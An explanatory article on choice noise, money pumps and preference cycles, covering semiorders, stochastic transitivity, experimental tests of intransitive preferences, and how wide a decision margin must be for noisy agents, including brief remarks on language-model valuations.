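# How large a trading margin do agents with noisy choices need?

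## What are choice noise, preference cycles and decision margins?

Decision theory describes an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, by its preferences among the things it could have. In the simplest version, each option has a number, called its utility, and the agent picks the option with the highest utility. Real agents' choices also vary randomly from one decision to the next, and this variation is called choice noise. For example, someone may pick one of two similar flats on Monday and the other on Thursday, although neither the flats nor the person's tastes have changed.

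Choice noise usually does little harm, since an agent that wavers between two options probably values them about equally. It does more harm in trade, because a counterparty can charge for every change of mind. The agent may pay to swap one thing for another, pay again for a third, and pay once more to get the first one back. A decision margin guards against this by having the agent accept a trade only when the gain seems larger than a set amount. The agent then also rejects some trades that would have left it better off, so a margin can be too wide as well as too narrow.

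### The money pump

To compare gains with fees, we measure an agent's utility for a thing as the amount of money it would consider an equal exchange for that thing. If A is worth $100 to the agent and B is worth $101, swapping A for B brings a true gain of $1. This measure is reasonable as long as the stakes are small relative to the agent's wealth, so that a dollar matters about as much after the trade as before.

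An agent has a preference cycle when it chooses B over A, C over B and A over C, or makes the opposite choice in all three pairs. Suppose an agent with the first of these cycles starts with A and $10. A trader offers B in exchange for A and a $1 fee, and the agent accepts, leaving it with B and $9. The trader then offers C for B, and A for C, each for another $1. The agent accepts both trades, so it has A again but only $7. The trader can repeat this until the agent runs out of cash or its preferences change.

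A series of trades like this is a money pump. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) gave the original example in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*. Mr. S. can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each step up in rank outweighs $500. But he prefers assistant to full, because $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank. The department head takes $25 to move him from assistant to associate and another $25 to make him a full professor, then points out that he would prefer the assistant professorship he started with.

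The trader needs the agent's preference to be worth more than the fee. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends the usual assumption that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, and so should be willing to pay at least a tiny amount for it. The LessWrong forum post *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* questions whether a small enough payment always exists. If every possible charge exceeds the strength of an agent's cyclic preferences, nobody can profit from them. In practice, such an agent is almost indistinguishable from one that values the three things in the cycle equally.

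The standard money pump works on an agent that judges each offer as if it were the only one, which Gustafsson calls myopic choice. An agent that knows the whole series in advance can see that it would accept the third trade, that the second trade therefore leads back to its starting point minus a fee, and that it does better to stop after the first. Gustafsson also constructs sequences of offers that exploit agents with cyclic preferences even when they look ahead. The model below assumes myopic choice, which suits an agent that meets offers one at a time and does not know what is coming.

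### How a consistent agent can go round

An agent without the defect in Mr. S.'s preferences can be proved immune to some money pumps, but the proof does not cover agents with choice noise. *Money pumping*, another LessWrong post, shows that, given some background conditions, an agent is immune to any pump that returns it to exactly its original holdings if and only if its preferences are transitive. Transitive means that if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it also likes A at least as much as C. One of the background conditions is that the agent reverses a preference only when the circumstances are objectively different, and an agent with choice noise violates this condition.

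Suppose an agent has fixed values of $100 for A, $101 for B and $102 for C, and the trader still charges $1 per trade. Swapping A for B brings a true gain of $1, which the fee cancels, and the same goes for swapping B for C. Swapping C for A costs the agent $2 in value and $1 in fees. Now suppose the agent overrates the first trade by $0.50, the second by $0.40 and the third by $3.20. The three trades then look like net gains of $0.50, $0.40 and $0.20, so the agent takes them all and ends up back at A with $3 less.

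This can happen only if the agent makes a fresh error with each choice. If it had overrated A by $3.20 in every choice, it would have had a different but consistent ranking, with A on top, and would have refused the first trade. Davidson and colleagues made a similar point in 1955. They noted that Mr. S. necessarily makes his three choices at different times, so each might come from a momentary ranking that is perfectly rational. They therefore proposed treating preference as a lasting disposition and single choices as evidence of it. On this view, an observed cycle is some evidence of inconsistent preferences, but noise can also produce one.

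### The chance of accepting a trade

The common way to model this is to add a random error to the true gain. Write d for the true gain and e for the error, so that the apparent gain is d + e. The agent subtracts the fee f and accepts when what is left exceeds its margin m:

d + e − f > m

In other words, the error must be larger than m + f − d. If the noise is symmetric about zero, the chance of an error above some amount equals the chance of an error below minus that amount. Dividing by the standard deviation s, which measures how widely the errors spread, gives

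chance of acceptance = F((d − f − m) / s)

where F is the distribution function of the noise on a scale where its standard deviation is 1. It gives the share of errors that fall below any chosen value, so F(0) is one half. Here is one case, for a trade that really is worth making.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| d | true gain from the trade, in money | $3 |
| f | fee the counterparty charges | $1 |
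| s | standard deviation of the noise | $2 |
| m | decision margin | $0, then $2 |
| F | distribution function of the noise | normal (bell curve) |

With no margin, the agent accepts with probability F((3 − 1 − 0)/2) = F(1), or 84%. With a margin of $2, the probability falls to F(0), or 50%. If the trade has no true gain, so that accepting it just loses the $1 fee, the agent accepts it 31% of the time without a margin and about 7% of the time with the $2 margin. The margin reduces acceptance of the bad trade by a larger proportion, but it also makes the agent turn down many more good trades.

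The choice of F is a modelling decision. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024) describes the two standard error distributions for random utility models, in which each option's utility is a fixed value plus a random error and the agent picks the option with the highest total. The errors can be normal, or they can follow the Gumbel distribution, in which case the difference between two errors follows a logistic distribution. The choice makes little difference in the example, where a logistic F would give 86% and the normal gives 84%. Other kinds of noise depart further from this model.

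The fee f and the margin m appear in the formula only as a sum, so an agent with no margin facing a $3 fee accepts exactly as often as one with a $2 margin facing a $1 fee. However, the agent pays only the fee to the trader, not the margin. A trader who raises the fee to extract more money partly defeats the pump, because the agent becomes less likely to take the next step.

For the agent with A, B and C at $100, $101 and $102, the formula gives acceptance chances of 50%, 50% and 6.7% when s is $2 and there is no margin. The chance of accepting all three offers in a row is about 1.7%. But a trader can repeat each offer until the agent accepts. If the noise is fresh each time, a full round takes about 19 offers on average.

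### Luce's semiorder: a margin without noise

As s shrinks towards zero, the acceptance curve approaches a step. In the limit, the agent takes every trade whose true gain exceeds f + m and refuses every trade whose gain is smaller. This limiting case has its own literature, which began with the question of what happens when differences in utility are too small to notice.

Economists had generally assumed that indifference is transitive, so that someone indifferent between x and y, and between y and z, is also indifferent between x and z. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped this assumption, arguing that people cannot discriminate utility perfectly. He gave the example, quoted in Suzuki's (2010) *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, of a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Given 401 cups running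 from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, this person will be indifferent between any cup and its neighbour but will prefer the first to the last.

Luce's name for the resulting structure is a semiorder: a preference relation in which one option beats another only if its utility is higher by more than a fixed threshold. The idea is older than the name, and *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) traces it to Wiener in 1915 and Armstrong in 1939. There is also a definition that does not mention utility. Scott and Suppes required, as Suzuki sets out, that

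- no option beats itself;
- if w beats x and y beats z, then w beats z or y beats x;
- if w beats x and x beats y, then for any further option z, either w beats z or z beats y.

They proved that, on a finite set of options, these conditions hold exactly when some utility function and some positive threshold reproduce all the preferences. A noiseless agent's decision margin is therefore the same mathematical object as Luce's just noticeable difference, although the margin is a policy and the just noticeable difference is a limit of perception.

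Strict preferences of this kind cannot cycle, and the proof takes a few lines. Suppose B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, with threshold m. Then

u(B) − u(A) > m
u(C) − u(B) > m
u(A) − u(C) > m

Adding the three lines cancels everything on the left and gives 0 > 3m, which is false for any margin of zero or more. Indifference, however, need not be transitive. With A, B and C at $100, $101 and $102 and a threshold of $1.50, the agent is indifferent between A and B and between B and C, yet strictly prefers C to A. The proof fails when choices are noisy because the errors, unlike the true gains, need not cancel around the loop.

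Davidson and colleagues argued, a year before Luce's paper, that someone who regards every neighbouring pair in a sequence as equivalent will go from the best item to the worst in a series of equal swaps. The coffee drinker could go from one cube to five in 400 such swaps without objecting to any. They took this as a reason to require transitive indifference. A decision margin is a less demanding way to prevent this. The agent keeps what it has unless the gain is large enough, so it refuses equal swaps.

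The protection also depends on the agent having a single utility and no other criterion for settling cases below the threshold. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and so prefers the smaller amount for the sake of health. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. The threshold therefore helps cause a strict cycle: one over two, two over three, and three over one. Mr. S. is arguably in the same position, with rank as the tie-breaker whenever the salaries are close. Klimenko (2015), in *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World*, also identifies the combination of several criteria and imperfect discrimination as a condition under which intransitive preferences arise.

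*Eliciting the Just-Noticeable Difference* (Dziewulski, 2016) estimates such thresholds from supermarket scanner data on the food purchases of 494 households. The choices of 396 of them did not fit any single standard utility function. For each of these households, Dziewulski computed the smallest threshold at which a semiorder would fit. The median was about 7%, meaning that a household would notice a bundle of goods that was 7% larger. He fitted this number to the purchases rather than measuring what shoppers could perceive, and random error could have produced some of the inconsistencies.

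### What a margin saves and what it costs

The comments under *Money pumping* also include an informal argument that friction, or reluctance to trade, protects against money pumps. A reader described treating every exchange as having some chance of going wrong, and so swapping only when the new object is worth, say, 10% more than the old one. One reply was that this would leave no room for a pump, but that the reader would pass up some certain gains, which amounts to much the same as accepting certain losses. Another objection was that if the 10% is a false belief about risk, a clever trader can exploit that belief, for instance by selling insurance against a danger that does not exist. That objection is sound for beliefs, but it does not apply to a margin that is simply a rule for accepting trades, since an agent can follow the rule while judging the risks correctly.

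The size of a margin depends on a trade-off between losses to cycles and forgone gains from good trades. Over a full round, the agent's true gains and losses cancel, whatever the three things are worth, so the agent loses exactly three fees. In the running example, the patient trader collects $3 about every 19 offers, or 16 cents per offer. A $2 margin lengthens the round to about 174 offers and cuts the loss to under 2 cents per offer. But each time the agent refuses a trade with d greater than f, it gives up d − f. For the trade in the table, which is worth $2 after the fee, the same margin lowers the average gain per offer from $1.68 to $1.00.

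## Which kinds of noise can a margin protect against?

The acceptance formula assumes that the agent's errors follow a bell curve and are independent from one offer to the next. Psychologists and economists have other accounts of why choices vary, and a margin protects much less against some of the kinds of noise they describe. The agent may slip occasionally, regardless of the stakes. It may repeat the same error from one decision to the next. Or it may switch between several rankings, each of them consistent.

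### Fresh errors and trembles

The bell-shaped error is one kind of Fechnerian error, in which the chance of choosing wrongly falls as the utility difference between the options grows. A margin protects well against this kind of error because each extra dollar of margin increases the size of the error needed to cause a bad trade, and larger errors are rarer.

A tremble is a fixed chance of choosing at random, whatever the utility difference, as when someone misreads an offer or presses the wrong button. If the agent trembles with probability t and then in effect tosses a coin, it accepts even a terrible trade t/2 of the time. With both kinds of noise,

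chance of acceptance = t/2 + (1 − t) × F((d − f − m) / s)

The margin appears only in the second term, so acceptance never falls below t/2.

*Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions* (Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues, 2010) describes an earlier experiment that gives a rough idea of t in people. Ninety-two people chose between pairs of lotteries. In five of the pairs one lottery was plainly better, usually because it gave a higher chance of the best prize and a lower chance of the worst. People took the worse lottery in 13 of 920 choices, or 1.4%. In 40 other pairs, where neither lottery was better in every respect, people changed their choice 18.4% of the time when they saw the pair again. If all 13 mistakes were trembles, t was about 2.8%. The table applies that figure to a trade with no true gain and a $1 fee, and sets s to $2 where there is Fechnerian error.

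| Margin | Fechnerian error only | Trembles only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 30.9% | 1.4% | 31.4% |
| $2 | 6.7% | 1.4% | 7.9% |
| $4 | 0.6% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| $6 | 0.02% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

With Fechnerian error alone, the agent can make bad trades as rare as it likes by widening its margin. With both kinds of noise, a $4 margin removes nearly all of the avoidable mistakes, and a wider one makes the agent refuse more good trades while preventing almost no further mistakes. If trembles are the only noise, a margin prevents no mistakes and makes the agent miss good trades. The agent already refuses every bad trade except when it trembles, and a $2 margin would make it also refuse a trade worth $2 after the fee.

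Trembles also remove the limit that Fechnerian error puts on what a trader can charge. A trembling agent accepts a $100 fee as often as a $1 fee, so a trader who asks for $100 earns an average of $1.40 per offer instead of 1.4 cents. A cap on what the agent can pay in one trade, enforced separately from the agent's choices, protects against this better than a margin does.

### Errors that stay the same

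A fixed error in how the agent values an option cannot produce a cycle, because the agent's ranking is wrong but consistent. It can still cause a bad trade. Suppose A is worth $100, B $101 and C $102, but the agent always overrates A by $3, valuing it at $103. If it holds C and a trader offers A for a $0.50 fee, it accepts and loses $2 in value plus the fee, though it does this only once.

The total fees are also limited, because each accepted trade must raise the perceived value of the agent's holding by more than f + m. The fees can never add up to more than the gap between the lowest and highest perceived values, which is $2 here. A $0.50 margin would prevent the swap of C for A, but it would not correct the ranking. An agent that started with A would refuse to swap it for C whatever its margin.

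An error can also be specific to a pair of options. The agent might overrate A whenever it compares A with C, but not when it compares A with B. The agent described earlier paid three fees to get back to A because the trades looked like net gains of $0.50, $0.40 and $0.20. If those errors are fixed for each comparison, it will see the same gains on every later round. The trader then collects $3 every three offers, compared with $3 about every 19 offers when the errors are fresh and s is $2.

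A margin below $0.20 does not stop the cycle here, but with a margin of $0.20 or more, the agent always refuses to swap C for A. Repeating the question does not help, because the agent gives the same answer. An inconsistency that survives repetition is called a persistent discrepancy, and language models can have them too.

The line between a fixed error of this kind and a genuinely cyclical preference is hard to draw. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use a framework that covers both. They replace the utility difference u(x) − u(y) with a function v(x, y), the strength of preference for x over y, and require only that v(x, y) = −v(y, x). For an ordinary utility function, the strengths around a loop add up to zero. In general they need not, and v(B, A), v(C, B) and v(A, C) can all be positive. Some theories of choice predict this, such as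 regret theory, in which the value of an option depends on how much the chooser would regret missing the alternative. The margin that stops the cycle is the same whether v is positive because of a mistake or a taste.

### Switching between rankings

An agent's choices can also form a cycle even if it has a consistent ranking at every moment. *Transitivity of Preferences*, by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, gives the example of a student who meets his adviser three times a week and lets her pick between two places each time. She picks the alumni centre over the library in 20 of 30 cases, the library over the coffee shop in 20 of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre in 20 of 30. She teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays, and always picks the nearer place. Her ranking is consistent on any one day, but it changes with the building, so her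 majority choices over the term form a cycle.

Whether a trader can exploit such an agent depends on how quickly the agent switches rankings. Suppose the trades are free and the agent favours each step of a three-step loop under two of its three rankings. If it draws a new ranking before every offer, it accepts all three steps in a row with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%. If it keeps one ranking for the whole round, it refuses one of the steps, and the trader has to wait for the ranking to change.

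A margin helps only if it is wide compared with the swings in value. Say the agent values its current favourite at $10, the next at $5 and the last at $0, and is equally likely to have each of these rankings:

- C, then B, then A
- A, then C, then B
- B, then A, then C

Swapping A for B, B for C or C for A then looks like a $5 gain two-thirds of the time and a $10 loss otherwise. With a $1 fee, the agent accepts two-thirds of these offers until its margin reaches $4, and none after that. But the trader can also offer the reverse swaps, which each look like a $10 gain a third of the time, and the agent needs a $9 margin to refuse those too.

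The adviser gets a shorter walk each time she switches, so a small fee for switching might be worth paying. If so, a margin would block useful trades. The case for a margin is much stronger if the rankings are passing moods and the agent's underlying utility never changed, because then the agent gets nothing for the fees.

### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

How often an agent chooses each option can help tell these kinds of noise apart. Suppose it chooses many times between A and B, B and C, and A and C, with no fee and no margin, and picks A over B and B over C at least half the time each. Weak stochastic transitivity then requires it to pick A over C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to pick A over C at least as often as the larger of the other two rates. For example, if it picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, the weak condition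 requires it to pick A over C at least 50% of the time, and the strong condition at least 80%. *Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, studies an intermediate condition, moderate stochastic transitivity, which requires more than 60% in this example.

Fechnerian error satisfies the strong condition if s is the same for every pair. The difference in utility between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C, so it is at least as large as either, and the agent picks the better option more often when the difference is larger. If A, B and C have values of $100, $101 and $102 and s is $2, the agent picks B over A 69% of the time, C over B 69% and C over A 84%. Si (2026) notes in *Is Complexity the Problem?* that the strong condition also holds for any random utility model in which the options' errors are independent and follow the same distribution.

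The strong condition does not hold for every random utility model, because the errors may be correlated. The adviser's choices fit such a model and violate even the weak condition. Trembles satisfy both conditions if they are equally common for every pair, but may not otherwise. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give the example of someone with one fixed ranking who slips 5% of the time on two pairs and 25% on the third. This person chooses the higher-ranked option 95%, 95% and 75% of the time, which satisfies the weak condition but not the strong one. A fixed error in how an agent values an option satisfies both, since the agent follows a single ranking every time, but an error specific to a pair can violate both.

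People often violate the strong condition, usually by choosing less reliably between dissimilar options. He and Natenzon describe an experiment in which prison inmates in Michigan tried to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates picked it 85% of the time over the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time over the one with a different shape. If the noise is normally distributed, s was about 2.4 times as large for the dissimilar pair. A margin wide enough for swaps between similar things may therefore be much too narrow for swaps between dissimilar ones.

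This inference needs repeated choices by the same agent. In data on snack choices that Si reanalyses, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, but KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. This may be because chocolate and fruit are hard to compare, but the figures would be the same if some people always took the fruit, others always took the chocolate, and no individual was noisy.

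### Are people's cycles only noise?

The best-known evidence that people have cyclical preferences is an experiment that Amos Tversky published in 1969. Eight students chose between pairs drawn from five gambles, and saw each of the ten pairs 20 times. Tversky looked for violations of weak stochastic transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues objected that switching between consistent rankings can produce such violations, and in 2011 they reanalysed the data with a different test.

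Their test relies on the fact that in any consistent ranking, at least one and at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" are true. If someone's choices come from a mixture of consistent rankings, the three rates must therefore add up to between 1 and 2, a condition called the triangle inequality. The adviser's rates add up to exactly 2, so she passes. Rates of 90%, 90% and 30% add up to 2.1, so no mixture of consistent rankings can produce them.

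Six of Tversky's eight students had rates outside the permitted range, but only one by a statistically significant amount. Tversky had also picked these eight from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to cycles. In 107 other datasets, each pooled across many people, Regenwetter and colleagues found four significant violations, about what chance would produce. They then ran their own version of the experiment with 18 unscreened students, three sets of gambles and 20 repetitions of each pair. Two of the 54 datasets violated the condition significantly, and both came from the same person. The test had reasonable power, rejecting the mixture model 77% of the time in simulations with 1,000 sets of choice rates that no mixture of rankings could produce.

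In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) argues that someone with consistent preferences can fail the triangle inequality, and someone whose preferences are often cyclic can pass it. A person who always ranks A above B above C, but errs on 10% of choices between A and B, 10% between B and C, and 30% between A and C, will choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and C over A 30%. These rates fail. A person who follows one cycle a third of the time, the opposite cycle a third of the time and the ranking A, B, C the rest of the time has rates of 67%, 67% and 33%, which pass. Choice rates alone cannot distinguish these cases because they don't show which choices occurred together.

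Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, uses the patterns. Each person makes every choice twice within a short session. The model assumes that true preferences stay the same during the session, so any reversal is a slip. If the person slips with probability e, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so an 18% reversal rate implies that e is 10%. Researchers can then use the estimated slip rate to estimate how often the person's true preferences formed a cycle. The model allows true preferences to change between sessions.

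He applied it to gambles that other researchers had designed to produce cycles. In one set, X pays $15, $15 or $3 with equal chances, Y always pays $10, and Z pays $27, $5 or $5. X will probably pay more than Y, Y will probably pay more than Z, and Z will probably pay more than X, so anyone who picks the likelier winner chooses in a cycle. Birnbaum reanalyzed an earlier study of 100 people with 11 such sets and estimated that about 29% of true preference patterns were cycles, with statistically significant evidence in four of the sets. For the new experiment, he took the four sets that had produced the most cycles and had students face each choice 60 times over 30 sessions.

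Of the 22 students Birnbaum analysed, 20 had a consistent ranking as their most common pattern. But seven had significant cycles at least part of the time, and Birnbaum estimates that one of them had the likelier-winner cycle 95% of the time. Another had mixed patterns for most of the experiment, then chose in a perfect cycle in all four sets for the last eight sessions. This behaviour is hard to call noise. Yet the student's overall rates for one set were 45%, 100% and 33%, which satisfy both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality, so the older tests would have missed it.

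Alós-Ferrer and colleagues take another approach and use response times. People usually decide faster when the difference matters more to them, so choices that go against a person's preference tend to be slow. The test establishes a preference for x over y if, for every time limit t,

p(x) × G(t given x) ≥ p(y) × G(t given y)

where p(x) is the share of choices that went to x and G(t given x) is the proportion of those choices made within time t. In words, x must be at least level with y among the choices made within one second, within two seconds, and within any other limit. If so, v(x, y) cannot be negative under any noise that averages out to zero, as long as stronger preferences do produce faster choices. An inequality that is strict for some t establishes a strict preference.

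They applied this test to two existing datasets on lottery choices. In the larger one, 60 people made each choice 48 times. In the smaller one, 30 people made each choice 20 times in a brain scanner. The test could establish every preference around a loop for 21% of the possible loops in the larger dataset and 54% in the smaller one. Of these loops, 19% in the larger dataset and 14% in the smaller one were genuinely cyclical. Among the loops where the observed choices violated weak stochastic transitivity, the test confirmed a genuine cycle for 19% in the larger dataset and 40% in the smaller one, while the others might have been noise.

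The most common cycles resembled Mr. S.'s trade-offs between rank and salary. People repeatedly gave up a little of the prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then gave up a large part of that chance for a much bigger prize, which returned them to the gamble they started with. One participant chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of choices, and chose the $425 gamble over a 35% chance of $450 in 90% of choices. But the same person chose the $450 gamble over the $400 one 60% of the time. That is about 12 choices in 20, and someone choosing by coin flip would pick the $450 gamble at least that often a quarter of the time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call their evidence conclusive, which seems too strong for individual cycles like this one, although many people in both datasets had them.

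The disagreement is partly about what to count as error. Regenwetter and colleagues allow rankings to change from one choice to the next but allow no slips, whereas Birnbaum allows slips but assumes that rankings stay fixed within a session. The test of the triangle inequality also treats each repetition as independent, an assumption that 12 of Birnbaum's 22 students significantly violated. Three of the 22 significantly violated Birnbaum's own model. Some people do seem to have stable cycles, and the most convincing cases are those in which someone repeats the same cycle for many sessions. It is much less clear how common stable cycles are in ordinary choices. All these experiments used small gambles, many of them designed to produce cycles, and most people were consistent most of the time.

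### Why separate valuations overstate the noise

Another problem, raised by Loomes and colleagues, is that errors may not attach to each option separately. In their study, 274 students at three Spanish universities stated a cash value for each of six lotteries six times, and also chose between pairs of the lotteries six times. One lottery paid €22 with an 80% chance and otherwise nothing. Another paid €20 with an 80% chance and otherwise €8. The researchers compared every value a student gave for the first lottery with every value the same student gave for the second, and the first was higher 41% of the time. If each stated value were a true value plus its own independent error, students should have chosen the first lottery about that often. They chose it 55 times in 1,644, or 3.3%.

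The likely explanation is that people's attitude to risk varies from one occasion to the next, but they apply the same attitude to both lotteries when they compare them. The errors in the two valuations then rise and fall together, and mostly cancel in a direct choice. Almost any cautious attitude favours the lottery with the €8 consolation prize. An agent that estimated s from the spread of separate valuations could therefore set a margin far too wide for the swaps it faces. It should estimate s from repeated choices between the two things on offer.

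A second result supports the same conclusion. The students also matched each lottery to a chance of winning €120. Across three of the lotteries, from riskiest to safest, the spread of the cash values fell from €4.43 to €3.17 to €2.51, while the spread of the matching chances rose from 3.3 to 5.5 to 7.3 percentage points. If each lottery had its own amount of noise, both spreads should have moved in the same direction. Loomes and colleagues conclude that Fechnerian models are inappropriate for such choices, though they add that one experiment is not enough to discard the models. Their evidence counts against independent errors for each option, but not against the well-established finding that people make fewer mistakes when the difference between the options is large.

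Their data also contain a discrepancy that a trader could exploit. On average, students valued a 25% chance of €84 at €20.93 and a 55% chance of €36 at €17.48. Yet they chose the 55% chance in 1,119 of 1,644 direct choices. Of the 274 students, 122 typically put a higher value on the riskier lottery but chose the safer one, while only six did the reverse. Someone with these average answers could sell the safer lottery for €17.48, buy the riskier one for €20.93, and then swap it for the safer one, ending up with the original lottery and €3.45 less. With a margin, the trader would have to offer better terms on both the sale and the purchase, so a margin of about €1.73 would eliminate the profit.

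## How large must the margin be to stop cycles?

If an agent's errors can never exceed some limit, a wide enough margin rules out cycles. Normal and logistic noise have no limit, so a margin only makes cycles rarer, and the margin needed depends on how many offers the agent will face. The calculations below assume fresh noise at every decision and no trembles, since no margin protects against trembles. Figures without a named source are calculated from the acceptance formula.

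### When errors have a limit

Suppose the agent's error in valuing any one thing is at most b, in either direction. A swap involves two valuations. At worst, the agent overrates the thing on offer by b and underrates the thing it holds by b, so the apparent gain exceeds the true gain by at most 2b. The agent accepts only when the apparent gain minus the fee is more than m, so every trade it accepts satisfies

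d − f > m − 2b

With a margin of 2b, the right-hand side is zero, so the agent never accepts a trade that leaves it worse off. If b is $3, it needs a $6 margin. A narrower margin does not guarantee this if both errors can reach their limits at once. But if the agent knows exactly what its own holding is worth, only its valuation of the other item can be wrong, and a margin of b is enough.

Preventing cycles takes a slightly smaller margin than preventing every bad trade. The same condition can be written as d > m + f − 2b, so when the margin and the fee add up to 2b, every accepted trade has a positive true gain. A series of such trades can't return the agent to where it started. With b at $3 and a $1 fee, a $5 margin therefore makes cycles impossible, although the agent might still pay $1 for a true gain of ten cents. The agent shouldn't rely on the fee to justify a smaller margin, because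 the trader sets the fee and can lower it.

The 2b rule holds for any pattern of errors within the limit, fresh or fixed, but the limit may be far above the usual error. Suppose the apparent gain is right in 99% of decisions and is $10 too high or $10 too low, equally often, in the rest. Then s is only $1, but the agent needs a $10 margin. A smaller margin does nothing to prevent trades with no true gain and a negligible fee. The agent accepts such a trade 0.5% of the time whether its margin is $1 or $9.

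An agent can also set its own limit by discarding valuations that are too far from a reference, such as a market price. If the reference is always within $2 of what the thing is truly worth to the agent, and the agent discards any valuation more than $3 from the reference, then b is $5.

### Going straight round a loop

Without a limit on errors, the most a margin can do is make a full round unlikely. Consider a loop of n things, in which the agent swaps the first for the second and so on until it gets the first one back. It goes straight round if it accepts every offer the first time. With fresh noise, the chance of this is the product of the n acceptance chances:

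P = F(x₁) × F(x₂) × … × F(xₙ), where xᵢ = (dᵢ − f − m) / s

The true gains dᵢ add up to zero round the loop, so the average of the xᵢ is −(m + f)/s, whatever the things are worth. This gives a limit on P if F is log-concave, meaning that the graph of its logarithm never bends upwards. For such a curve, the average height at several points is never more than the height at the average point. Applied to ln F, this says

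(ln F(x₁) + … + ln F(xₙ)) / n ≤ ln F(−(m + f)/s)

and therefore

P ≤ F(−(m + f)/s)ⁿ

The two sides are equal when all the things are worth the same. Moving their values apart makes some trades more likely to be accepted and others less likely, and the decreases are proportionally larger than the increases. In the running example without a margin, the chance of a straight round was about 1.7%, compared with a limit of 2.9% for any three things under the same conditions.

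Normal and logistic noise both qualify. Bagnoli and Bergstrom (2004), in *Log-concave Probability and its Applications*, prove that F is log-concave whenever its density (the curve whose area gives the probabilities) is smooth and log-concave. The normal density is log-concave because its logarithm is a downward-opening parabola. They also show that truncation preserves log-concavity, so F is still log-concave if the agent discards extreme errors.

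In a random utility model, each option has its own error. If the two errors are independent and have the same standard deviation, s is about 1.4 times that standard deviation. An appendix to *Liquidity Provision with Adverse Selection and Inventory Costs* (2021) includes the result that the sum of two independent log-concave errors is also log-concave. Their difference is log-concave too, because reversing the sign of an error mirrors its distribution, which leaves it log-concave.

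The next table gives the highest possible chance of a straight round when the fee is negligible.

| Margin | Three things, normal noise | Three things, logistic noise | Two things, normal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 1 s | 0.0040 | 0.0028 | 0.025 |
| 2 s | 0.000012 | 0.000017 | 0.00052 |
| 3 s | 0.0000000025 | 0.00000008 | 0.0000018 |

A margin of three standard deviations cuts the chance of a cycle among three things from one in eight to about one in 400 million. The last column is included because a trader can pump a noisy agent with only two things. The agent may swap A for B and then, with a fresh error, swap B back for A. It then pays two fees to end up where it began, though this isn't a preference cycle in the usual sense. This is also much more likely than a longer loop, since only two errors have to favor the trader.

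The first row also helps explain why researchers looking for genuine cycles ask people the same questions twice. Someone who is indifferent between three options and chooses at random produces one of the two possible cycles a quarter of the time, but has only a 1 in 32 chance of producing the same cycle both times. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2009), in *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, found that few people repeated an intransitive pattern, and concluded that all their participants might have had transitive preferences.

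### Noise that breaks the limit

Log-concavity is a stronger condition than Fechnerian error. *Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice* (Ryan, 2019) defines Fechnerian error so that the error rate may stay level as the utility difference grows. Noise with two peaks can satisfy this definition and still exceed the limit.

Suppose the agent overrates a trade by $1.50 in 49% of decisions, underrates it by $1.50 in another 49%, and is exactly right in the remaining 2%. It holds C, worth $102, and a trader offers B for C, A for B and C for A, with no fee. The first two trades each lose the agent $1, and it accepts each one 49% of the time. The last gains it $2, so it always accepts. The chance of a straight round is 24%, which is about twice the limit for log-concave noise, and a $0.40 margin would not reduce that chance.

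Language models may have two-peaked noise, because a model could give one figure under one reading of a question and a different figure under another. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) divide each dollar valuation from a language model into a best-fitting utility, a persistent discrepancy and noise that varies from call to call. They allow for two peaks because they do not require the answers to a question to be normally distributed, symmetric or single-peaked.

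Noise with fat tails, which makes very large errors less rare, breaks the limit by much more. Bagnoli and Bergstrom list Student's t and the Cauchy distribution among those that are not log-concave. The Cauchy distribution has no finite standard deviation, but we can set its scale so that half of all errors are smaller than $1 in either direction. Say the agent has a $10 margin and the fee is negligible. If A, B and C are worth the same, a straight round takes three separate errors above $10, which has a chance of about 0.003%. If they are worth $100, $120 and $140, the agent will nearly always make the correct swaps of A for B and B for C, and the trader then needs only one error of more than $50 to get it to swap C for A. This raises the chance of a straight round to 0.6%, nearly 190 times as high.

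### Repeated offers

The tiny chances of completing a straight round apply only if a single refusal ends the attempt. If the trader can repeat a refused offer, the agent's large errors don't have to come in a row, because the agent keeps whatever it last accepted while the trader waits for the next error.

If the agent accepts an offer with probability p each time, the average wait is 1/p offers. For two things of equal worth, normal noise and a negligible fee, that is 2 offers with no margin, about 6 with a margin of one standard deviation, 44 with two and 741 with three. A cycle through three such things takes three times as long. With a margin of three standard deviations, the agent would accept all three trades in a row only once in 400 million attempts, but a trader who repeats each offer until the agent accepts would complete the cycle in about 2,200 offers on average, or 37 minutes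 at one offer a second.

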